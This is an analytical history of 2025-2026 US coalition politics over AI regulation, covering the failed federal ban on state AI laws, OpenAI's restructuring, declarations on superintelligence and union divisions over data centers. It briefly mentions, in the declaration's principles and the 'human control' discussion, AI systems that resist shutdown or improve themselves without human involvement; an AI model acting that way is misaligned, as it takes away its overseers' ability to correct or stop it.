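Preemption means a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. The House's version, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. On 22 May the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the budget bill that contained the ban. By then, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, members had exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties.

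Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators can strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal funding. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he first proposed to keep states that regulated AI out of a $42 billion broadband fund, then only out of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Technology companies, investors and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, supported the ban, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China.

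The table shows what the ban's opponents stood to lose. Its sources are letters to Congress from the AFL-CIO (2025) and the 77 organisations, the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), and Axios's *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The count of state officials comes from Inside Privacy.

| Opponents | What they feared losing | How they opposed the ban |
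|---|---|---|
| State officials | Power to enforce hundreds of existing and planned laws | Objections from 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states |
| Unions | Rules on driverless vehicles, hospital algorithms, monitoring at work and copied likenesses | A letter from the AFL-CIO and 32 other labor organisations |
| Musicians and performers | Laws against voice cloning, and bills to make developers disclose training data | A letter from more than 30 creative-industry groups |
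| Child-safety groups | Bills on sexualised AI companions and social media algorithms | A letter from 77 organisations |
| Civil-rights groups | Testing rules for facial recognition in three states, and action on algorithmic discrimination | A letter from more than 50 organisations |
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | State bills on the most powerful models, especially in New York and California | Lobbying, legal analysis and joint letters with child-safety groups |

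The Songwriters of North America (2025) opposed the ban, telling senators that for many of its members, state law had been the only quick and accessible way to fight unauthorised use of their work. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, sent a separate letter calling the ban a "give-away to Big Tech companies", Godoy reported for Reuters. O'Brien had spoken at the 2024 Republican convention, so Republican senators could not easily dismiss him as partisan.

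These groups coordinated mainly by signing one another's letters. On 25 June Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, sent the Senate a letter whose signatories included Encode AI, DAIR, the Service Employees International Union, National Nurses United and the Leadership Conference. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) acknowledged that the signatories would disagree about other parts of the budget bill, but said that on this provision "we are united". It also warned of harms ranging from automated rent decisions to help with making biological weapons. Two years earlier Gebru, DAIR's founder, had accused the people behind the pause letter of fearmongering.

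On 30 June more than 130 organisations signed another letter, led by Common Sense Media, Encode AI and two other groups. The Future of Life Institute signed it alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the NAACP and foundations set up by bereaved parents. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor MIRI signed either letter, though they may have lobbied separately.

The organisations had a shared demand and joint signatures, but no pooled budget or joint demonstration has turned up. They also shared some material. The fact sheet *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a labor think tank, links to letters from the AFL-CIO and from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group whose work includes catastrophic risk.

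Conservatives also campaigned against the ban. The activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and asked viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty", and he texted Trump urging him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation opposed the ban too. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who first proposed it, told the Associated Press that Republican hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor" (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). A left-wing coalition in 2023 could not have supplied that hostility.

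### Blackburn changes her mind

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cared particularly about children's safety online and about Nashville's musicians. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, the first state law to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI, as the Nashville Scene reported. On 18 June she appeared with Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to oppose the ban. But on Sunday 29 June she agreed a compromise with Cruz. The ban would last five years and would spare laws on child safety and likenesses. She hoped that Cruz would then help advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

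The exemptions protected a law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That evening Mackenzie Arnold, who had attended one of Schumer's forums, and Charlie Bullock published *The AI Moratorium* (2025) for the Institute for Law & AI, the new name of the Legal Priorities Project. They pointed out that the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to save, applies almost entirely to AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by design. The act would probably have lost its exemption, and a company could have sued any state that tried to enforce such a law.

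Advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the compromise "without our input", and the AFL-CIO urged senators to reject the deal in its *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban*. Davis and Bannon reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. By late Monday she had abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in moving to delete the ban. The Senate agreed, 99 to 1, early on 1 July. Blackburn's reason, according to her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), was that Big Tech could have continued "to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

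Accounts differ over who persuaded Blackburn. *Marsha Blackburn* (Chow, 2025), a *TIME* profile, gives most weight to criticism from child-safety campaigners, while the Associated Press stresses the role of conservatives. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI with much of the result, but doubts that the vote showed support for their cause. It guesses that a ban limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed.

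That guess fits Blackburn's conduct, since the deal she accepted on Sunday would have given up every state law on catastrophic risk. The other senators' choices are harder to guess. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so only four Republicans had to join them to remove the ban. The lopsided vote doesn't show what those senators would have done, because Cruz and others who had backed the ban gave up once they saw they would lose.

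### The second attempt and the executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, and the ban's opponents quickly reassembled. AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on 20 November on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) describes another letter from parents, unions, artists and environmentalists. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for the ban, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

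Trump responded on 11 December with an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to agree. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO, Encode AI and others accused Trump of infringing states' rights while offering no federal alternative.

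The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave state child-safety protections alone. That exemption could have kept Common Sense Media and Blackburn out of the next fight, while leaving unions and catastrophic-risk advocates in it.

### What the states did with their powers

Two bills on the most powerful AI models had survived in state legislatures, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. It does not require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models or forbid them to release a dangerous one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what an early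 version of SB 1047 allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model.

Labor and child-safety groups had less success in Sacramento. Of the three groups, only the catastrophic-risk advocates got their main California bill signed that year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the AFL-CIO was preparing model AI bills for the states, and that Lorena Gonzalez, who led California's labor federation, had felt "an urgency" as soon as the federal ban failed. But in October Newsom vetoed her federation's bill to restrict automated firing and discipline. He also vetoed a bill, backed by Common Sense Media, to keep risky companion chatbots away from children, and signed a milder one.

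### The campaign over OpenAI's corporate form

Some of the same groups were also trying to keep OpenAI under the control of its non-profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object under charity law.

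More than 50 organisations, including foundations and the California Teamsters, asked California's attorney general to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring. Many of the charities feared that investors would get billions of dollars in assets that belonged to the public. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, Hinton and Stuart Russell wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to keep the non-profit in charge because its legal duty was to humanity, not to shareholders. Encode had already supported Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring in court. The Teamsters could want the same decision as Hinton from the same official without believing that AI might cause extinction.

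OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. In October it reorganised on terms that left the non-profit with a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general also secured a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. Public Citizen, which had campaigned against the change, still opposed the deal. OpenAI had meanwhile subpoenaed several of its critics, including Encode, partly to find out whether Musk was funding them.

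### Why this was easier than an alliance in 2023

The opponents of the federal ban did not have to agree about AI. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute. A nurse defending rules on hospital software and a songwriter defending the ELVIS Act could ask senators for the same vote, and neither had to argue that their concern mattered more or less than extinction. The coalition also had no programme that allies could dilute by adding their own demands.

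In 2023 the groups had far fewer state AI laws to defend, and the industry had not yet asked Congress to cancel them all. To ally that spring, the groups would have had to write a joint demand, which is much harder than opposing someone else's proposal. Their best opportunity was probably the first month of the writers' strike, but a statement supporting the strikers would have helped only one side of the alliance.

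Contacts made since 2023 also helped. Before Encode led letters with Common Sense Media, it had campaigned with the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Senators had published a text that night, and the Institute for Law & AI offered musicians and parents a lawyer's reading of it that they could use immediately.

Such an alliance is easy to split, because a government can exempt the laws one member cares about and ban the rest. Blackburn accepted an offer like this for about a day in 2025. According to *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), by June 2026 she was preparing a bill, agreed with the White House, that would enact child-safety legislation in exchange for preempting state AI laws. Common Sense Media had rejected preemption in March 2026.

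## Joint declarations and the dispute over diluted demands, October 2025 to May 2026

The groups that defeated the federal ban on state AI laws only had to agree on what they opposed, but between October 2025 and May 2026 several of them also signed texts stating what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute organised two of these texts, and labor organisations led the third. During the same period, catastrophic-risk advocates argued about whether such alliances would dilute their demands.

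### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the pause letter.

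Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, signed this statement too. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, but no union. In its introduction to the statement, however, the institute put "human economic obsolescence" first among the dangers and extinction last.

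The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing, unregulated pace of development. Max Tegmark based his claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" on the second figure. The 64% figure is a better measure of that opposition because it comes from a question about superintelligence.

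### Drafting without the companies

About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026 to finish a much longer text. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives.

The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies came to dominate such events because of their size and money. In 2017, by contrast, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed 23 principles for AI research that the institute had drawn up at a conference in Asilomar, California. Critics had distrusted the pause letter and the extinction statement partly because of Musk and the chief executives, and leaving them out removed that reason for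 distrust. The declaration's signatories nevertheless include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft AI.

The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five headings, and signatories agree with their "spirit". Its catastrophic-risk demands go beyond those of the October statement. It repeats the statement's ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions, and adds calls for off-switches on powerful systems and independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous one. It also opposes systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown.

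The allies' own demands fared worse. The principles cover child protection, monopolies, privacy, labels for AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives, but none mentions collective bargaining, discrimination or permission to train on creative work. The text also doesn't mention digital replicas, although SAG-AFTRA signed it. The principles closest to union demands are that AI's benefits should be "shared broadly" and that decisions about AI's role in transforming work should have democratic support. They would also give people rights over their personal data, including data used for training, but an illustrator's portfolio is not usually personal data.

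The AFL-CIO Technology Institute attached its own statement to make up for this. The statement listed eight policies, including bargaining rights, copyright protection, civil rights and a voice for workers in AI research. The institute also said it supported the "spirit" of the principles and affirmed the five headings. It did not mention superintelligence, so its position on the ban is unclear.

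The Technology Institute also wrote that AI "does not supersede" the knowledge and hands-on work that many jobs require, and warned against conceding that its adoption was inevitable. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), Tegmark said at the launch that superintelligence could by definition replace every human job. So the 2023 dispute over what AI could become remained unresolved, but the two organisations signed the same text, much as Stix and Maas had proposed in 2021.

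The AFL-CIO itself did not sign. The Future of Life Institute first listed the federation as a signatory, then corrected the listing to the Technology Institute, a separate body.

The American Federation of Teachers went further than the AFL-CIO. Its president, Randi Weingarten, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting, and told Nguyen that her side had talked a great deal with Tegmark over the previous few months. "We've been on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it," she said. She and Tegmark had each compared AI rules to aviation safety in the autumn of 2023. Her remark is some of the best evidence that one large union and the institute stayed apart in 2023 because they were unaware of each other's efforts, rather than out of dislike. But she made it two and a half years later, when relations were friendly, and was speaking only about her own union.

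### Whittaker's signature

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, also endorsed the declaration (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). In 2023 she had called the extinction warnings a "ghost story", objecting that AI capable of causing extinction was not close and that the companies would shape and weaken any regulation they asked for. The declaration answers the second objection, since no company helped draft it and one of its principles opposes letting AI companies have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them.

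Whittaker did not have to give up the first objection, because the word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions, and of risks to democracy and privacy. So the institute kept the demand that catastrophic-risk advocates cared about most, but gave other reasons for it. Whittaker's signature is good evidence that a leading critic could join such an alliance, but not that she had changed her mind about extinction.

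### The workers' letter

In the spring of 2026 forty organisations sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the center of any federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute led the effort with the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, We Build Progress and Workshop. This time the AFL-CIO signed, along with the teachers' federation, the service employees' union, the Writers Guild of America West, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The signatories warned of discrimination, lost privacy and economic instability, and asked that federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling" so that states could go further.

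Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed before delivery. The Future of Life Institute added its name afterwards, by 7 May.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Workers' letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | March 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Convened by | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | Economic Policy Institute, AFL-CIO Technology Institute, We Build Progress, Workshop |
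| Signed by | Individuals, including AI scientists, faith leaders, former officials and actors | SAG-AFTRA, American Federation of Teachers, AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Public Citizen, faith and conservative groups | AFL-CIO, large unions, Leadership Conference, Public Citizen, Encode AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Demand about catastrophic risk | Ban on superintelligence until it meets two conditions | The same ban, with off-switches and independent review | None |
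| Demand about work | None | Shared prosperity and democratic support for changes to work | Federal protections for workers that states may exceed |

The workers' letter did not dilute a catastrophic-risk demand, because its organisers had none. The institute publicly backed someone else's cause, which no catastrophic-risk organisation is known to have done for the striking writers in 2023. It also stood to benefit, because a federal law that let states go further would have let them keep laws on the most powerful models, such as California's SB 53.

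### Leicht and McCoy

Anton Leicht published a case against a popular safety movement in September 2025, a few weeks before the statement. Leicht argued that members of a movement judge its success by its specific demands and may feel betrayed when leaders change them, but that safety policy has to change with the technology. A campaign for a pause at GPT-4's level or a fixed limit on training computation would have been unworkable by 2025. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so Leicht argued that leaders would struggle to justify new demands, and that members who joined out of anger at technology companies would pull the movement towards bias, inequality or the environment.

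Leicht also thought that paying to build a movement would make real opposition to AI look as if donors had bought it. A politician cares little about 5,000 anti-AI votes in themselves, but may take them as a sign that many more people feel the same way. The votes are no longer such a sign if donors organised the voters. In Leicht's account, the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine.

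Alex McCoy of Humans First disagreed. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes the group as a mixture of right and left that includes a co-founder of Women for Trump. McCoy told Transformer in April 2026 that Leicht's view was "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" found among safety advocates. He argued that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, that the organised groups that took part would shape the result, and that the advocates' concerns would be left out if they stayed out of politics. McCoy expected people to protest over jobs, surveillance and children, and he blamed these problems on the same small number of unaccountable investors and executives who worried the advocates.

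The declaration counts against Leicht's prediction. The institute allied with unions, churches and parents' groups, and the declaration kept the superintelligence ban and added safeguards. Nguyen reports that at least 94% of those present approved every principle, which with 90 people means at most about five dissenters. But the institute convened the meeting and could choose the guests, and such agreement is easier to get when the host has picked people who are likely to agree. When unions were the conveners, the result contained nothing on catastrophic risk.

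The second result is also awkward for McCoy. Three organisations that work on catastrophic risk signed the workers' letter, but signing did not get any of their own demands into it. They would probably have had to help write the letter, and one of the three joined only after Congress had received it. SAG-AFTRA had been in the same position with SB 1047, which it endorsed only once the text was final.

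Instead of a mass movement, Leicht proposed groups that speak for particular people, modeled on Encode. The teachers' federation and SAG-AFTRA are such groups. The institute's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, is closer to what Leicht feared. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on it in five states.

### Credibility and the extinction message

Some events bear out Leicht's fear that a public campaign would damage the experts' reputation. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to direct its public engagement, because clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and according to Transformer the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public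 chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack.

Both incidents involved people who took the risk of extinction very seriously, and neither came from an alliance with unions or artists. They are a reason for advocates to talk carefully about extinction, with or without allies. Transformer's writer adds that the climate movement grew without much violence against oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people a better option than violence.

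Other evidence suggests that extinction is a poor subject for recruiting the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder, describes a trial that Social Change Lab ran that March with 3,467 British adults, who were randomly assigned to read about different harms from AI. Willingness to act scored 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job loss, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. These scores are probably relative to the highest one, not percentages of readers willing to act.

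Leicht could cite this trial to show that a mass movement would not stay focused on extinction, and McCoy to show that advocates need allies. The founder proposes that the public make AI impossible for politicians to ignore and that experts turn the pressure into workable rules.

The founder cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. It followed the death of the teenager Molly Russell and her father's campaign about what Instagram had shown her. Ministers have since extended the law several times, and it now covers AI chatbots. The example shows that a law about one harm can expand to others. But the act has expanded to similar harms, such as intimate deepfakes, and stopping a laboratory from training a model would be a much larger step.

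Leicht worries that present harms will crowd out extinction risk, the reverse of the claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms. Both arguments depend on politicians having limited attention, but neither side measured how limited it was.

### One demand or thirty-three

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wanted allies but did not want to trade demands with them. Some people had urged them to simplify their message to being anti-AI by also opposing AI art and robotic weapons. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they refuse because they want to include people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. They write, "Nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity," and say that anyone who cares about those other subjects should work on them separately.

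Yudkowsky and Soares use the Cold War as their example. The United States and the Soviet Union each thought the other a terrible threat, but both saw nuclear war as a different kind of danger. So they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, without settling their other disputes. The analogy works best for governments, which could each enforce their side of a bargain. A union that joins a single-issue campaign has only its allies' word that they will care about its members later, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not promise that they will.

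Yudkowsky and Soares expected that people would not stay united if they had to agree on a long list of demands before working on superintelligence. The October statement avoids such a list, but the declaration includes one. So far the declaration has attracted more organisations. It has been signed by 313 of them, while the October statement's signatories are mainly individuals. A union needs something to show its members, and the declaration gave it principles on children, liability and monopolies.

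The drafters partly followed Yudkowsky and Soares's advice by leaving out subjects that might have divided the signatories. The declaration takes no side on AI art. One participant told Nguyen that people in New Orleans had quickly agreed that weapons should not kill on an AI's decision alone, but the final text opposes only AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Some of the conservatives might well have declined to sign a longer list of demands that included bargaining rights and payment for training data.

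### Agreement on a word

Another worry is that allies may agree on a word but mean different things by it. People on LessWrong call this a conflationary alliance. The members stay together until someone, such as a legislator, has to define the word.

The statement's introduction defines "superintelligence" as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release lowers this to "most" cognitive tasks, which a developer would reach sooner. The signatories in Hardin differ more than these two definitions do. For Stuart Russell, the danger was extinction. Gordon-Levitt wrote that when big technology companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children, turns people into "slop junkies" and earns "zillions of dollars" from advertising. A law against manipulative chatbots would address much of his complaint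 without restricting research on smarter-than-human AI.

The signatories disagree about whether they asked for a ban. The text calls for a "prohibition", but Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligence immoral and "completely unnecessary", which suggests that he would not want it even if it were safe. Signatories with these two views can campaign together until scientists say that the first condition, safety, has been met, but they would then be opponents.

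The declaration contains similar ambiguities. "Human control" could mean a nurse's authority to overrule a hospital's software or the ability to shut down an AI that is resisting. The drafters handled this ambiguity fairly well by spelling out the two meanings in separate principles. The "safety testing" principle is narrower than its name suggests. It would have companies test chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts and worsening mental illness, and does not mention biological weapons.

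Advocates who think only drastic measures would help, such as an international halt enforced through control of chips, have the most to fear from vague wording. Allies who joined over chatbots and jobs would have little reason to accept the burdens of such a halt unless they also believed that smarter-than-human AI was coming and that nobody could control it. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute's statement gives little sign that the institute believed this. The allies' reasons matter much less for measures that several groups already want, such as liability or whistleblower protection.

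### Signatures, money and votes

Signing one of these texts committed an organisation to very little. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* accepted only its "spirit", and nothing in it obliges them to lobby for the superintelligence ban or to oppose a politician who rejects it. Individual signatures carry even less commitment. About 5,000 of those on the October statement came through Ekō, a campaign group that claims 23 million members. That is about one member in 4,600, though Ekō may not have asked them all.

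The Future of Life Institute spent money and staff time on the alliance. The participants' page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows that by January 2026 the institute had one employee for labor outreach and another for relations with religious groups. The page also lists people from the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI's US branch, although a listing does not prove that someone attended. No catastrophic-risk organisation is known to have had a similar labor post in 2023.

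Even so, the institute's $8 million was small beside the industry's money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, had reported raising more than $75 million by April 2026, which it could spend on elections. The institute is a charity and cannot support candidates, so it needed its allies to turn agreement into votes.

Weingarten saw the alliance that way. She told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on legislators by itself, and that a larger coalition would start with a statement of principles. But no record has turned up that, by May 2026, any union had spent money to support the superintelligence ban, called on its members to march for it, or made it a condition for endorsing a candidate.

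## Unions divided over data centers and AI, June to December 2026

In June 2026 leaders of the AFL-CIO's 65 unions met in Minneapolis, where they attacked surveillance by employers, digital replicas and discriminatory algorithms. Several also opposed halting construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). That spring SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside ControlAI and PauseAI, two groups that campaign against superintelligence. Over the next six months the unions became more divided. Construction unions joined OpenAI in a campaign for more data centers, while the AFT's president called for a pause on the most dangerous AI.

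### What construction unions gain

Data centers have kept many construction workers employed. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential building. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. At July's pace, stopping all work on data centers for a year would delay about $78 billion of construction.

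AI companies have given much of their data center construction to union labor and gained political allies. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March to train workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for a campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. By October, electrical workers and plumbers had formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centers (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*).

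Union leaders also argue for data centers in towns that don't want them. Fortune (2026) reports that they answer complaints about water and electricity bills more bluntly than company executives do. It quotes Rob Bair, a building-trades leader in Pennsylvania, saying the projects "create a hell of a lot of construction jobs".

Construction unions can delay AI development by refusing to work, which neither the screenwriters nor the catastrophic-risk advocates could do in 2023. OpenAI needs electricians to build its data centers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public hostility to AI puts these unions in a good position to demand safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits. Such a deal would resemble the bargain Harry Bridges struck with the shipping companies. So far the unions have used their influence to get data centers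 built, and no agreement has turned up in which they asked for limits on the AI that runs in them.

### The electricians' case and the office workers' reply

In August Don Slaiman, political coordinator of a Washington-area electricians' local, wrote in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centers if it wants to keep using Instagram, online banking and chatbots. The local's members have had far more hours of work on data centers in Northern Virginia, and it has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. In September Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* that labor must unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible.

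Slaiman's examples are weak. Instagram and online banking worked before the AI boom, and the dispute is about building new data centers, not closing old ones. The argument about apprentices is much stronger, because they would lose work immediately in a halt.

Turner is in effect asking electricians to give up wages now to protect other people's future jobs. A halt might not protect those jobs either, since companies could keep replacing office staff with models that run in existing data centers. It would do more to slow the development of larger models, at least if companies could not build abroad instead. Catastrophic-risk advocates might therefore gain more from Turner's proposal than some of Turner's own members.

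Other unions' positions also follow their members' work. The Teamsters, whose members drive trucks, want a human safety operator in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. The public employees' union AFSCME passed a resolution on data centers in August, and the preamble to its *Data Centers* (2026) discusses at length the strain that data centers put on water utilities. Arthur Wheaton, a labor scholar at Cornell, told Bomey, "One loses, the other might gain."

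### The AFL-CIO's compromise

The AFL-CIO has to represent both sides. The building-trades coalition is among the federation's largest members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). In June, AFL-CIO delegates easily passed *Resolution 7* (2026), which came from the executive council and gave each side most of what it wanted.

For performers, writers and office workers, the delegates promised to fight the training of AI on copyrighted work without consent or payment. They backed the NO FAKES Act, which SAG-AFTRA had endorsed at a Senate forum in 2023, and demanded that employers bargain over AI at work. For construction workers, they demanded that union labor build, run and maintain data centers in the United States. Data center owners would have to pay their fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs, which would address some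 of the neighbors' complaints without stopping any projects.

Catastrophic-risk advocates could find some useful language in the resolution. The delegates wanted working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop AI, and they promised to campaign with civil-society groups and philanthropies for laws in every state. But they did not mention extinction, loss of control or a halt to AI development, and they described AI systems as "unproven" and often fundamentally flawed. The federation's official view of AI is still close to that of the pause letter's critics in 2023.

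### Sanders's moratorium and the November votes

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt data center construction until the federal government sets safeguards. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants among the bill's backers. These unions' members do not build data centers. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, told Axios that data centers could be built responsibly and would serve hospitals and universities.

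The bill would affect catastrophic risk only indirectly. Developers could still train larger models on the computers they already have, but at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the growth of training costs, they would need new data centers before long. A US law would not stop them from building those in other countries.

Congress has not passed the bill, but on 3 November voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

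The opponents complained mainly about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The AI Now Institute saw the results as a rejection of "the AI buildout", which is probably too broad a reading. Someone can vote against a noisy data center nearby and still use ChatGPT every day, and a company that loses in one town can try another. But people who rarely named AI as a priority in national polls did turn out against a part of the industry they could see. Mills Rodrigo argues that labor cannot use this anger unless unions agree with one another or defy some of the most powerful unions.

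### Two federal bills that would override state laws

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years but could still regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

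In exchange, Congress would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of property damage. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost 30 times the maximum fine under California's SB 53, one of the state laws the draft would replace.

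Artists would have lost AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, and part of its law on watermarks. Unions had less to lose directly because state rules on monitoring workers or on hospital algorithms mostly concern how employers use AI.

Unions nevertheless gave the bluntest response. In the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, and Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, answered "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to a few trillion-dollar companies. Their statement echoed one from the AFL-CIO.

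Groups concerned with catastrophic risk also opposed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought the federal rules too weak to justify blocking state laws.

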